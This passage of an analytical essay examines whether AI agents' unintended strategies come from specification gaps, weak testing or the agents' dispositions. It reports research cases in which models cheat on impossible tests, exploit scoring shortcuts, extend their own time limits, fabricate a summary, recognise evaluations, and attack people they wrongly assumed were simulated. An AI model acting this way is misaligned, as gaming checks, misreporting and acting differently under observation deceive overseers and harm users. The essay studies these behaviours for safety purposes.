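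A simpler example with two attributes shows the mechanism. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts of two things a person values, and let the true value be ln *a* + ln *b*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. The amounts must add up to 10. The agent's reward is only ln *a*.

| *a* | *b* | Reward: ln *a* | True value: ln *a* + ln *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
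| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

An agent that starts at (2, 8) first raises both the reward and the true value by moving to (5, 5). Moving from there to (9.9, 0.1) raises the reward from 1.61 to 2.29 but lowers the true value from 3.22 to about zero. The next step adds less than 0.01 to the reward and lowers the true value by another 2.3. The loss grows without limit as *b* approaches zero. The agent takes resources from *b* only because it needs them for *a*, and its reward includes no penalty for doing so.

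Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its reward ends up at its lowest possible level. This may be harmless when that level is high enough. If *b* could not have fallen below 4, the agent would have stopped at (6, 4), where the true value is 3.18, only slightly below the best possible.

Serious harm requires two further conditions. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The true value then ends up below any given level if that attribute's minimum is low enough. Diminishing returns like those in the table are a typical reason the first condition holds.

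The hypothetical agent with the full disk partly fits the model. Disk space is the shared resource, the script rewards free space, and the customer records are the omitted attribute. But the administrator asked only for usage below 70%, so the agent had no reason to keep deleting after that. The model describes an agent that raises its score without limit, and its most extreme results don't apply to tasks with a fixed target. The omission still led to the loss of the firm's records.

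Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also draw two remedies from their model. One is for the agent to leave unchanged everything its reward doesn't include, but they concede that this is hard when the list of such things is long and unknown. The other is for a person to check the state of the world regularly and change the reward. They prove that this can guarantee improvement for a time if the agent wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too much between checks. Broad autonomy makes the second remedy harder to use, because people check less often and the agent does more between checks.

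### Can a partial reward ever be safe?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent's reward omits something and that resources are scarce. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) drop the scarcity assumption and ask when any proxy, or stand-in for the true reward, is safe to optimise.

Their definition compares policies. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and it may involve chance. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under the proxy and J₂(π) for what it earns under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

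J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement under the proxy but actually makes performance worse. If no two policies are related in this way, the proxy is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. If one plan beats another under this proxy, it does so by at least one point. The proxy omits only the kitchen, which is worth one point, so the owner can't value the winning plan less than the other.

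The second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act randomly. Suppose plan X gives the attic a 60% chance of being cleaned and ignores the other rooms, while plan Y gives the attic a 50% chance and always cleans the kitchen. X scores 0.6 on the proxy and Y scores 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. In the proxy score, a small gain in something it rewards now outweighs a large loss in something it leaves out.

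Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly always so. If the agent may use any policy, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies as equal. The first kind of proxy leaves out nothing that affects the ranking, and a proxy that ranks all policies as equal gives the agent no guidance. The same result holds for only the policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that hardly use chance.

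The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that depends only on the present state and action, and a continuous range of policies. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank all the policies as the true reward does. So restricting what an agent can do may make a partial reward safe.

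The definition is also very strict, because a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find it. Harmless reversals count as well. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would be a poor result under a dishwashing reward but a very good one in reality. They say hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, which at the time of writing was usually avoidable in practice with some care.

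*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive". Its alternative compares the agent with a reference policy, such as whatever people did before. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy achieves less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its method of repairing a reward can rule out hacking in this sense. This result is more encouraging for repair, but it guarantees only that the repaired agent does at least as well as the reference policy, which may itself perform poorly.

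The impossibility result therefore strongly supports one part of the view, that almost any partial specification has gaps. But a system whose specification has gaps can still fail for other reasons, so the result doesn't show that a gap caused any particular failure.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers reached a similar conclusion much earlier about agreements between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an agent's reward to a contract. An ideal contract would specify what each party owes in every possible situation, but real contracts almost never do. Their example is a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. This seemingly complete promise doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

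Contracts can have gaps because nobody thought of a situation, covering it would cost too much, or no court could check the facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each cause in AI. A developer may fail to foresee a case, decide that covering it isn't worth the effort, have no workable way to reward the right behaviour, or plan to revise the reward later. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models and likewise calls complete contracts practically infeasible.

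Contract theory also has a version of the two-attribute example. Schools can easily measure test scores, but creative problem-solving is hard to measure. If schools pay teachers by test scores, teachers may spend their time on test preparation. The economists Holmström and Milgrom therefore argued that a fixed salary can be better, even though it gives no incentive to raise scores. This would mean that developers should sometimes reward an AI agent less strongly for a measurable goal than they could.

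Yet people manage well with incomplete contracts. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it because a court might make her pay for the damage, her employer might fire her, and she would feel bad about breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that norms and courts supply implied terms in this way. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

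Adding a rule about vases wouldn't solve the general problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment for people with urgent injuries, breaking the vase may be right, unless perhaps the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing all such norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want agents that can consult norms from outside their own reward, as the worker does.

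This makes the contract comparison awkward for the view that specifications are to blame. The worker and the robot have the same contract, but only the robot breaks the vase. The accident requires both a gap in the specification and an agent that doesn't fill it. The second condition hardly mattered for the robots of 2018, since they had no way to learn about vases. Current language models have learned a great deal about human norms, and Dharna and colleagues grant that these models have some of the common sense that older systems lacked.

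Language models still exploit gaps in their specifications. In a system called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles meant to cover many skills, and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use. The second model copied these skills into its labels, so the collection seemed far more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. Any human puzzle-writer would have known that false labels were unwelcome, even with no rule against them.

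### A view that cannot be wrong

The main objection to this view is that any bad outcome can be blamed on the specification. The AI Scientist is a system that carries out machine-learning research by itself. Its developers limited each experiment to two hours, and when one took too long, the system edited its own code to extend the limit to four. A defender of the view can reply that the developers should have made the limit impossible to edit. But a defender could say something similar about any bad outcome, because a strict enough environment would have prevented it. If every unwanted outcome is a specification gap by definition, the view explains nothing and no evidence could count against it.

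This problem is more likely when the specification is defined broadly. Krakovna and colleagues include the environment in it, and they admit that there is no objective way to separate desirable surprises like Move 37 from undesirable ones like the flipped block. Dharna and colleagues' categories also depend partly on hindsight. They write that the same behaviour would have counted as a flawed score if the *StarCraft* team had penalised agents for leaving the battlefield instead of changing the boundary.

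In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) distinguish specification problems from robustness problems, which could help defend the view. They built small grid environments in which the agent observes a reward, R, but not a performance score, R*, that measures what the designers want. An environment poses a specification problem if R and R* differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same, because the agent then has the right goal but may still fail to achieve it.

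In one specification problem, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for each step. A box blocks the way, and an agent taking the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it can't be moved back. The hidden score subtracts 10 points for that, but the reward the agent sees doesn't include this penalty. The other specification problems concern off-switches, absent supervisors and errors in the reward. The robustness problems include conditions that change after training and environments where the agent can modify itself.

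This makes the view testable, since a specification gap can't cause a failure in a robustness problem. Such failures are common. Leike and colleagues tested two learning methods, which generally did well on the visible reward but struggled to get the best score in the robustness problems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) repeated the tests with language models. In one set of results, an agent averaged 45.98 points on a robustness task called Island Navigation but −34.12 on another in which conditions change. The reward was exactly right in both, so not all of an agent's failures are specification gaps, at least in these small worlds.

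Whether an environment poses a specification problem can depend on how researchers define what they want, even when the grid is much the same. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of Leike and colleagues' environments. Leike and colleagues treat the off-switch as a specification problem, but the later paper sets the reward R equal to the hidden score R* and describes safety there as purely a matter of behaviour. In another environment, the agent can pick up an item worth five points that makes most of its later actions random. Leike and colleagues class this as a robustness problem. The later paper subtracts the five points from the hidden score, which then differs from the reward, making this a specification problem.

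Nobody has written R* down outside a gridworld. Leike and colleagues say that in real cases the desired behaviour defines it only implicitly, and that even the designer has no direct access to it. After an accident, people have to reconstruct what they wanted, and they can easily include whatever would have ruled the accident out. When they do, the distinction doesn't answer the objection.

Judging the strategy by the specification as it stood does help, as in the case of the full disk. By that standard, shield farming was a specification gap, because the damage reward favoured it. The tokamak controller's use of the wrong coils was also a gap, because its objective did not include mechanical strain. The AI Scientist's longer run is different because the two-hour rule already forbade it, although the developers had left the rule where the system could change it.

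Another of the collected cases falls outside the view. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a version of the shooter *Doom* inside a neural network that imitated the game. The agent got a high score by moving in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from ever shooting fireballs, a strategy that would fail in the real game. This was a gap on Krakovna and colleagues' broad definition, because the imitation was part of the specification. But the score in the real game would have been an accurate measure of the strategy, and getting that score only required running the agent there.

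## The view that better testing would have found them

The main alternative to blaming specifications is to blame too little testing. On this view, most unforeseen strategies are like the *Doom* agent's in that more testing before release could have revealed them.

This view is strongest for strategies that follow from rules the team already knows, such as the mine climbing in *Deus Ex*. A defender of testing can agree with Juul that missing it was a fact about the designers rather than the game, since a good enough search will find anything that follows from known rules. No designer has time to think through every combination of mechanics, but a program can try many more of them.

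Developers of AI agents also have an advantage over game studios. A studio has to guess from its testers how strangers will play. An AI developer can test the same agent it plans to release, running it thousands of times on copies of a server that it can wipe afterwards. Johnson had to wait for players to make that many attempts, but an AI developer can run them before release. If the agent uses some strategy in 1% of runs, the chance that 500 independent runs all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

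### Machines that play to find faults

In *Towards LLM-Based Automatic Playtest*, Zhao and Tang (2025) call playtesting, in which people play a video game to test it, time-consuming and expensive. Studios commonly add scripted characters that walk through the levels by themselves. These often follow a navigation mesh, a map of where designers expect characters to walk, so they seldom do anything unexpected.

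Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at EA tried reinforcement learning instead in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They built small test levels, one of which had a faulty wall that characters could walk through. Their agents received a reward for moving towards a goal and an equal penalty for moving away. The learning agents found the shortcut through the wall, but the scripted character never did. Another level had five areas where a player would get stuck, and the researchers identified all five from the places where agents ran out of time. They estimated that their few machines played at the pace of 3,000 people.

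These agents had no reason to go anywhere that didn't bring them closer to a goal. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead rewarded agents for reaching new places. A position counted as new if it was more than five metres from every recorded position, and the reward for returning to it shrank to zero over 500 visits. The map was 500 by 500 metres and 50 metres high, with climbable walls, elevators and long series of jumps. It took 320 agents about 24 hours to explore 90% of it, whereas agents that moved at random reached only the parts that were easy to reach.

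The curious agents found every sticking place the researchers had planted, as well as some unintended faults. They could climb a platform without using its elevator because of the slope of the walls at one corner. They also got stuck in a gap between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky.

Testing can cover 90% of a map without covering 90% of the strategies, because a player can reach the same ledge by a staircase or a ladder of mines. But if designers believe a ledge is out of reach, a record of an agent standing on it is enough to make them look for the route.

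### Language models as playtesters

More recent automated testers use language models, which can read a quest and work out what the player has to do. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, tried one called TITAN on 20 tasks from two commercial online role-playing games. The tasks contained bugs that the developers already knew about but the testers did not. Three professional testers who were new to both games also did the tasks.

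The professionals completed every task but visited an average of only 27% of the possible states in one game and 41% in the other. TITAN completed 95% of the tasks and visited 72% and 74% of the states. It reported 82% of the bugs, and the professionals reported about 18%. There were few bugs (the paper mentions nine, which doesn't quite fit its own percentages), so the exact shares mean little, but the gap is large. This suggests that people who test by following a quest's instructions will miss much of what players can do in it.

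Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, tested newer models at Riot Games. They used *Dogwood*, an unpublished role-playing game, so that no model could have read a walkthrough. Each of 48 quest scenarios came in a clean version and a version with one planted bug. The playing model received only the quest giver's identity and the starting location. It tried to finish the quest and filed a report whenever something differed from what it expected. A second model, which had the game's code and the list of planted bugs, judged the reports.

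The two best players, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the 48 planted bugs. Some of these were design problems rather than broken code. For example, a quest might require an item that appears 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. GPT-6 Astra also found 11 faults that nobody had planted. The judge rejected none of its 67 reports as false and left one undecided.

Such testers can also play in different styles at low cost. When Maniar and Banatt told the model to win by heroic conquest, it fought the Goblin King, and when they told it to avoid unneeded conflict, it finished the game through diplomacy. A full playthrough with one of the smaller models cost a median of $0.69, although these runs skipped the fighting.

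The best models still missed 17 planted bugs. Maniar and Banatt can count these because they planted them, but they don't know how many other faults remain in *Dogwood*. A developer testing a new agent knows none of the faults in advance, and has to estimate what the tests missed from what they found.

### What a thousand clean runs can show

If an agent has the same unknown chance *p* of failing in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in 1,000 runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is below 5% when *p* is above about 0.003, so a developer who sees 1,000 runs without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For *n* runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

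| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero. But if a developer can accept at most one failure in a million runs, it takes three million runs without a failure to show by repetition alone that the agent meets that limit. With 3,000 hour-long runs going at once, that is about six weeks of testing, and any change to the agent may mean starting again.

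More sampling is a poor way to study very rare behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in *n*, *n* samples will almost always contain no examples. Such samples can therefore rarely distinguish a chance of one in 10¹⁰ from one in 10²⁰.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to a failure that the tester can recognise. Someone worried about unforeseen strategies will also want to know how likely the next run is to show something new. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme treats this as a problem ecologists have already studied. An ecologist who samples insects in a forest won't see every species, but can estimate how much the sample missed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the parallel in software, where a program generates test inputs and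 an analysis sorts them into "species" by what they make the software do.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample is a new species is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. If 1,000 runs of an agent include 40 strategies that each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next run shows a new strategy is about 40/1,000 = 4%. The reasoning is that a run chosen at random from the 1,000 has a 4% chance of showing a strategy that appears in none of the other 999, and such a run would have been a discovery if it had come last.

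This is a good answer to the complaint that testers can never know what they have missed. They can't name the missing strategies, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up and keep testing until that rate is low enough. But the estimate doesn't show whether the new strategies will be harmful, and it depends on how finely the tester sorts them. If the tester records only "pass" and "fail", there are just two species, and the estimated chance of finding a new one is zero once each has appeared twice.

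It also holds only for the kind of run that the tester sampled, as an EA study of the ice hockey game *NHL 26* illustrates. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie. Of 20 runs of ordinary reinforcement learning, nine ended with the same kind of shot from the left of the goal and 11 with a backhand from the right. No strategy appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that another such run finds a new one is zero.

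The researchers then changed the reward so that, after each round of training, the next agent earned nothing for a shot of the same type within two metres of one already found. The agents then found eight more ways to score. The estimate of zero may well have been right for a 21st run of the old training, but it didn't predict what players would find if they wanted something other than the two easiest goals.

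When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. This supports the view that a wider search would catch more. The method was less useful for checking fixes, because two searches with different random starts found somewhat different strategies. An exploit that doesn't reappear after a fix may still be there, so a person has to retry it by hand.

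### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test in which nothing goes wrong can contain more information than the rule of three uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a bad answer. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying. The researchers estimate this chance by sampling many answers to the same query, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

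Some queries have much higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest probability in a large set of queries will usually exceed the highest in a small one. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that *Q*(*n*) rises in a regular way. For large *n*, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by roughly the same factor.

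Suppose, for illustration, that the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹. Developers could then use a test of 1,000 queries that produced no bad answers to predict serious trouble at 100,000.

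The real method fits this relationship to the ten worst queries in the test. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast, for example, whether models would give instructions for making dangerous chemicals. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, but warn that these answers may not match what a model does in more open situations.

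This is progress on failures that developers can describe in advance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives direct probability estimates for individual rare events, which could feed into such forecasts. Producing examples of a rare behaviour is harder. *PosteriorBench* (2026) found no method that does so both efficiently and faithfully, even when a simple text pattern defines the behaviour.

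All of this work starts from a behaviour that somebody has already named. A team would have to think of climbing walls with mines before it could use this work to forecast how often players will do it. Good–Turing estimation is better suited to unforeseen strategies, although its results are much less specific.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

A search can find a bad strategy without anyone recognising it as bad. In the first version of the full-disk case, the script passes an agent that deletes the firm's only customer records. After 100 such passes, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3%, even if the agent had deleted the records every time. More runs don't solve the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong, which software engineers call the oracle problem.

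*NHL 26* has the same problem. Fuchs and colleagues say their method can't tell an exploit from an intended way of scoring, so a person has to review what it finds. Even the way they recorded strategies relied on the assumption that agents score by shooting. The software recorded a strategy only when an agent took a shot, but some agents learned to score without shooting.

Automated oracles usually check for signs of failure. TITAN's oracles check for crashes, stalled tasks and actions that take far too long, and about 30% of their alarms are false. A player who finishes a quest quickly by an unintended shortcut would probably set off none of these alarms. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* notes that the part of a testing system that explores and the part that judges can be learned separately, and that progress on one may do little for the other.

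A defender of testing can reply that people are oracles too, since they can recognize unwanted behavior without a written rule. The *StarCraft* team discovered its agents' tricks by watching them play, and an administrator who looked at the disk after a trial run would have seen that the records were gone. On this view, testing finds specification gaps as well as testing gaps, provided that someone looks at more than the score.

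An oracle can also flag an exploit without specifying the method in advance. Gordillo and colleagues let designers draw a boundary around the playable area and mark regions that no player should enter. The system recorded the path of any agent that crossed one of these lines, however it got there. The *Deus Ex* team could have caught the mine climbers this way, but only if it had decided beforehand that leaving the area was wrong.

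The reply works well for a few hundred runs but less well for a few million, because nobody can watch that many. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, then discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found no further cases as serious as the four. That is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but the first pass would have skipped any transcript in which a model did something bad without leaving such signs.

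The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has similar difficulty counting how often they cheat. It revised its automated detector several times and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified, but it still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the detector may miss some cases.

Language models may narrow this gap. In *Dogwood*, they identified misleading directions and other design problems without being given a list of what to look for. Such a tester might well flag the loss of a firm's only customer records. But it could also miss the same problems as the agent it is checking, especially if both run on the same model.

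### When deployment differs from the test

The second version of the full-disk case has a good oracle but unrepresentative tests. By the rule of three, the 20 clean runs put the agent's failure rate on disks with working backups below about 15%, but they put no limit on its failure rate on a server whose backups have stopped.

Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries after release. They suggest drawing tests from past use or a small trial release, and making new forecasts as real queries come in. This should work when the future resembles the past, but they concede that attackers adapt to a model and that people put more capable models to new uses.

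The testing view explains a failure only if an affordable testing programme, designed without knowledge of the accident, would probably have caught it. The standard is needed because somebody can say after any accident that the team should have tested for whatever went wrong, just as somebody can always blame the specification. Broken backups meet the standard because they are common and a team that relies on backups has good reason to test the agent without them. The standard excludes a failure that happens once in ten million runs under conditions nobody had reason to suspect.

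An agent can also make a test unrepresentative by recognising it. In one test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI itself describes the model as considering that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

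At that rate, only 40 runs in 1,000 would lack such reasoning. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, those 40 may be the only runs that resemble ordinary use. Forty runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, compared with 0.3% for all 1,000. The possible failure rate may be higher still, since a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

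But a model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses some evidence on this from Anthropic's own audits of the model. A judge model reviewed readings of the model's internal activity and, in 43% of the audit transcripts, connected the model's recognition of a test with a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

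A model may behave well because it suspects a test, but that suspicion is a weaker reason to discount bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting unwanted behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

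So testing is still a good way to find harmful behavior in an agent, but a much weaker way to show that there is none, particularly if the agent can tell it is being tested.

### How car makers handle the two kinds of gap

Engineers of automated driving have to deal with unforeseen situations and incomplete specifications at the same time. ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. For example, a car's camera can work as designed and the car can still mistake a white lorry for the sky.

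The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can analyse the known hazardous scenarios one by one, but they have to search for the unknown ones, for instance through simulation and long drives on real roads. When they find one, they add it to the known scenarios, change the system or restrict where it may operate, and test again. The aim is to make the remaining risk acceptably small, because no search can show that they have found every hazardous scenario.

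Under ISO 21448, an insufficient specification and an untested scenario can both explain the same failure. A hazard requires a weakness in the system, in either its specification or its performance, and a triggering condition that exposes it. Suppose the specification for an automatic brake covers pedestrians only at marked crossings. It is insufficient from the start, but it does no harm until someone steps into the road elsewhere. Testing with pedestrians in unusual places would reveal the gap, which a better specification would close.

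The first two versions of the full-disk case fit this pattern. In the first, the specification has no rule about unique records, a weakness triggered by a folder with no second copy. In the second, the agent performs badly because it trusts an old status file when the backup is broken. A wider search could have found either problem, but the repairs differ. The third version fits poorly because the agent knew that the rule forbade the deletion.

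## The view that the cause lies in what the agent is disposed to do

In the third version of the full-disk case, the agent already knew that the rule forbade the deletion, so neither a fuller rule nor a wider test would have removed the problem. On a third view, many real failures are like this, and their cause is the agent's disposition, meaning what it tends to do when what people want differs from what scores well. The mine climbers in *Deus Ex* are not a close parallel, because they kept to what Juul calls the game contract and used only moves the game allowed.

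METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached this diagnosis in June 2025. It had monitored models' chains of thought, the working notes they write before acting, and catalogued cases where they exploited the scoring of its tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes the exploits to misalignment, on the grounds that the models were aware that users did not want this behaviour and cheated anyway. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) notes that in one of METR's tests, models such as OpenAI's o3 replaced the timing function to trick the scoring program.

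It is harder to show that a model knew it was cheating than to show that it cheated. Few people would think a user wanted a doctored clock, but that isn't evidence that the model recognised this.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

ImpossibleBench at least leaves little doubt that the agents cheated. Zhong and colleagues took programming tasks from two existing collections and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written task. If the task is to recognise prime numbers, for example, a test might require the program to reject 7. No correct program can pass, so an agent that passes must have departed from the task.

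In the "one-off" version of the tests, one expected answer was wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stayed in place beside a new one that required a different answer. Agents had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

As of October 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained puzzles. Some agents edited the tests. Others recognised the exact test and returned the answer it required, or counted how often the test had called their program so they could return a different answer to the same input the second time. GPT-5 once created a value that equalled any text, which satisfied two tests that required it to equal two different words.

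These agents had instructions to stop, but the software made them complete a fixed number of turns and reported each failed attempt back to them. When Zhong and colleagues added a way to end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So for the OpenAI models, much of the cheating depended on having no permitted way to end the task, which is a fault in the set-up as well as in the model.

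A pass also doesn't prove that the agent knew it was breaking the rules. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence. The agent kept the old behaviour and justified this as backward compatibility, which is a legitimate reason in ordinary programming. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

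Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, applied the same idea to newer models and also examined their reasoning. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the written task, and ran each model 120 times. Two judge models then read the reasoning and final reports from the runs in which an agent cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Of those, agent called it a hack or cheating | Of those, agent explained the conflict clearly |
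|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 42% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 35% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 57% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 31% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 17% | 0% |

In 97% of the cheating runs, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the task. This does not prove that it knowingly violated its user's wishes, because an agent can recognise a conflict and still not know which side the user would want it to follow. Agents were told to follow the written task, and also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, but they were not told which took priority. In one run, DeepSeek reasoned, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them."

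The agents called their own approach a hack or cheating in 34% of these runs, which is better evidence that they knew. The only unambiguous ban was on editing the test file, and they broke it in 27 of the 467 cheating runs, or about 6%. By this strictest standard, knowing violations were a small part of the total, although some may be missing from the summaries that GPT-5.6 and Gemini provide in place of their full reasoning.

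When Ozer and Nti added a short instruction that the written task took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in 280 further runs. That result favours the specification view, because the same models did what people wanted once they were told what it was. But the two Claude models had reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 original runs, without the instruction. Its absence did harm only in models that were inclined to pursue the score when it conflicted with the task.

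### Shortcuts that agents could have left alone

When a task is impossible, honest work can only fail. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) made the shortcut optional. Its agents had to build programs that predict a number or a label from a table of data. In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as a single user or device, and those sources appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could learn the general pattern or look up each source's average in the training data. The lookup improved the public score but was useless on a hidden test with new sources.

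Judge models classed 57.1% of the results from seven agents as reward hacking. For six of the seven, another judge model found signs of awareness in at least 88% of the clear cases, but "awareness" included different behaviors. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its reward-hacking runs but still submitted the result.

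Half of the runs had no instruction about validity, only the goal of getting the best score. In those runs, looking up a user's average may not be a violation. It is a sensible method if the finished program will be used on the same users again, and the agents were not told otherwise. These cases look more like specification gaps. The other half are more troubling, because a warning against such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

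*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers more than programming and data tasks. Its eight settings include a sales assistant that can meet its quota only by logging an invalid sale, a customer service agent that can withhold the rating link from angry customers, and a multiple-choice test in which the model learns that a wrong answer will score highest. In a data-entry setting, one of the task files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of a nonexistent article.

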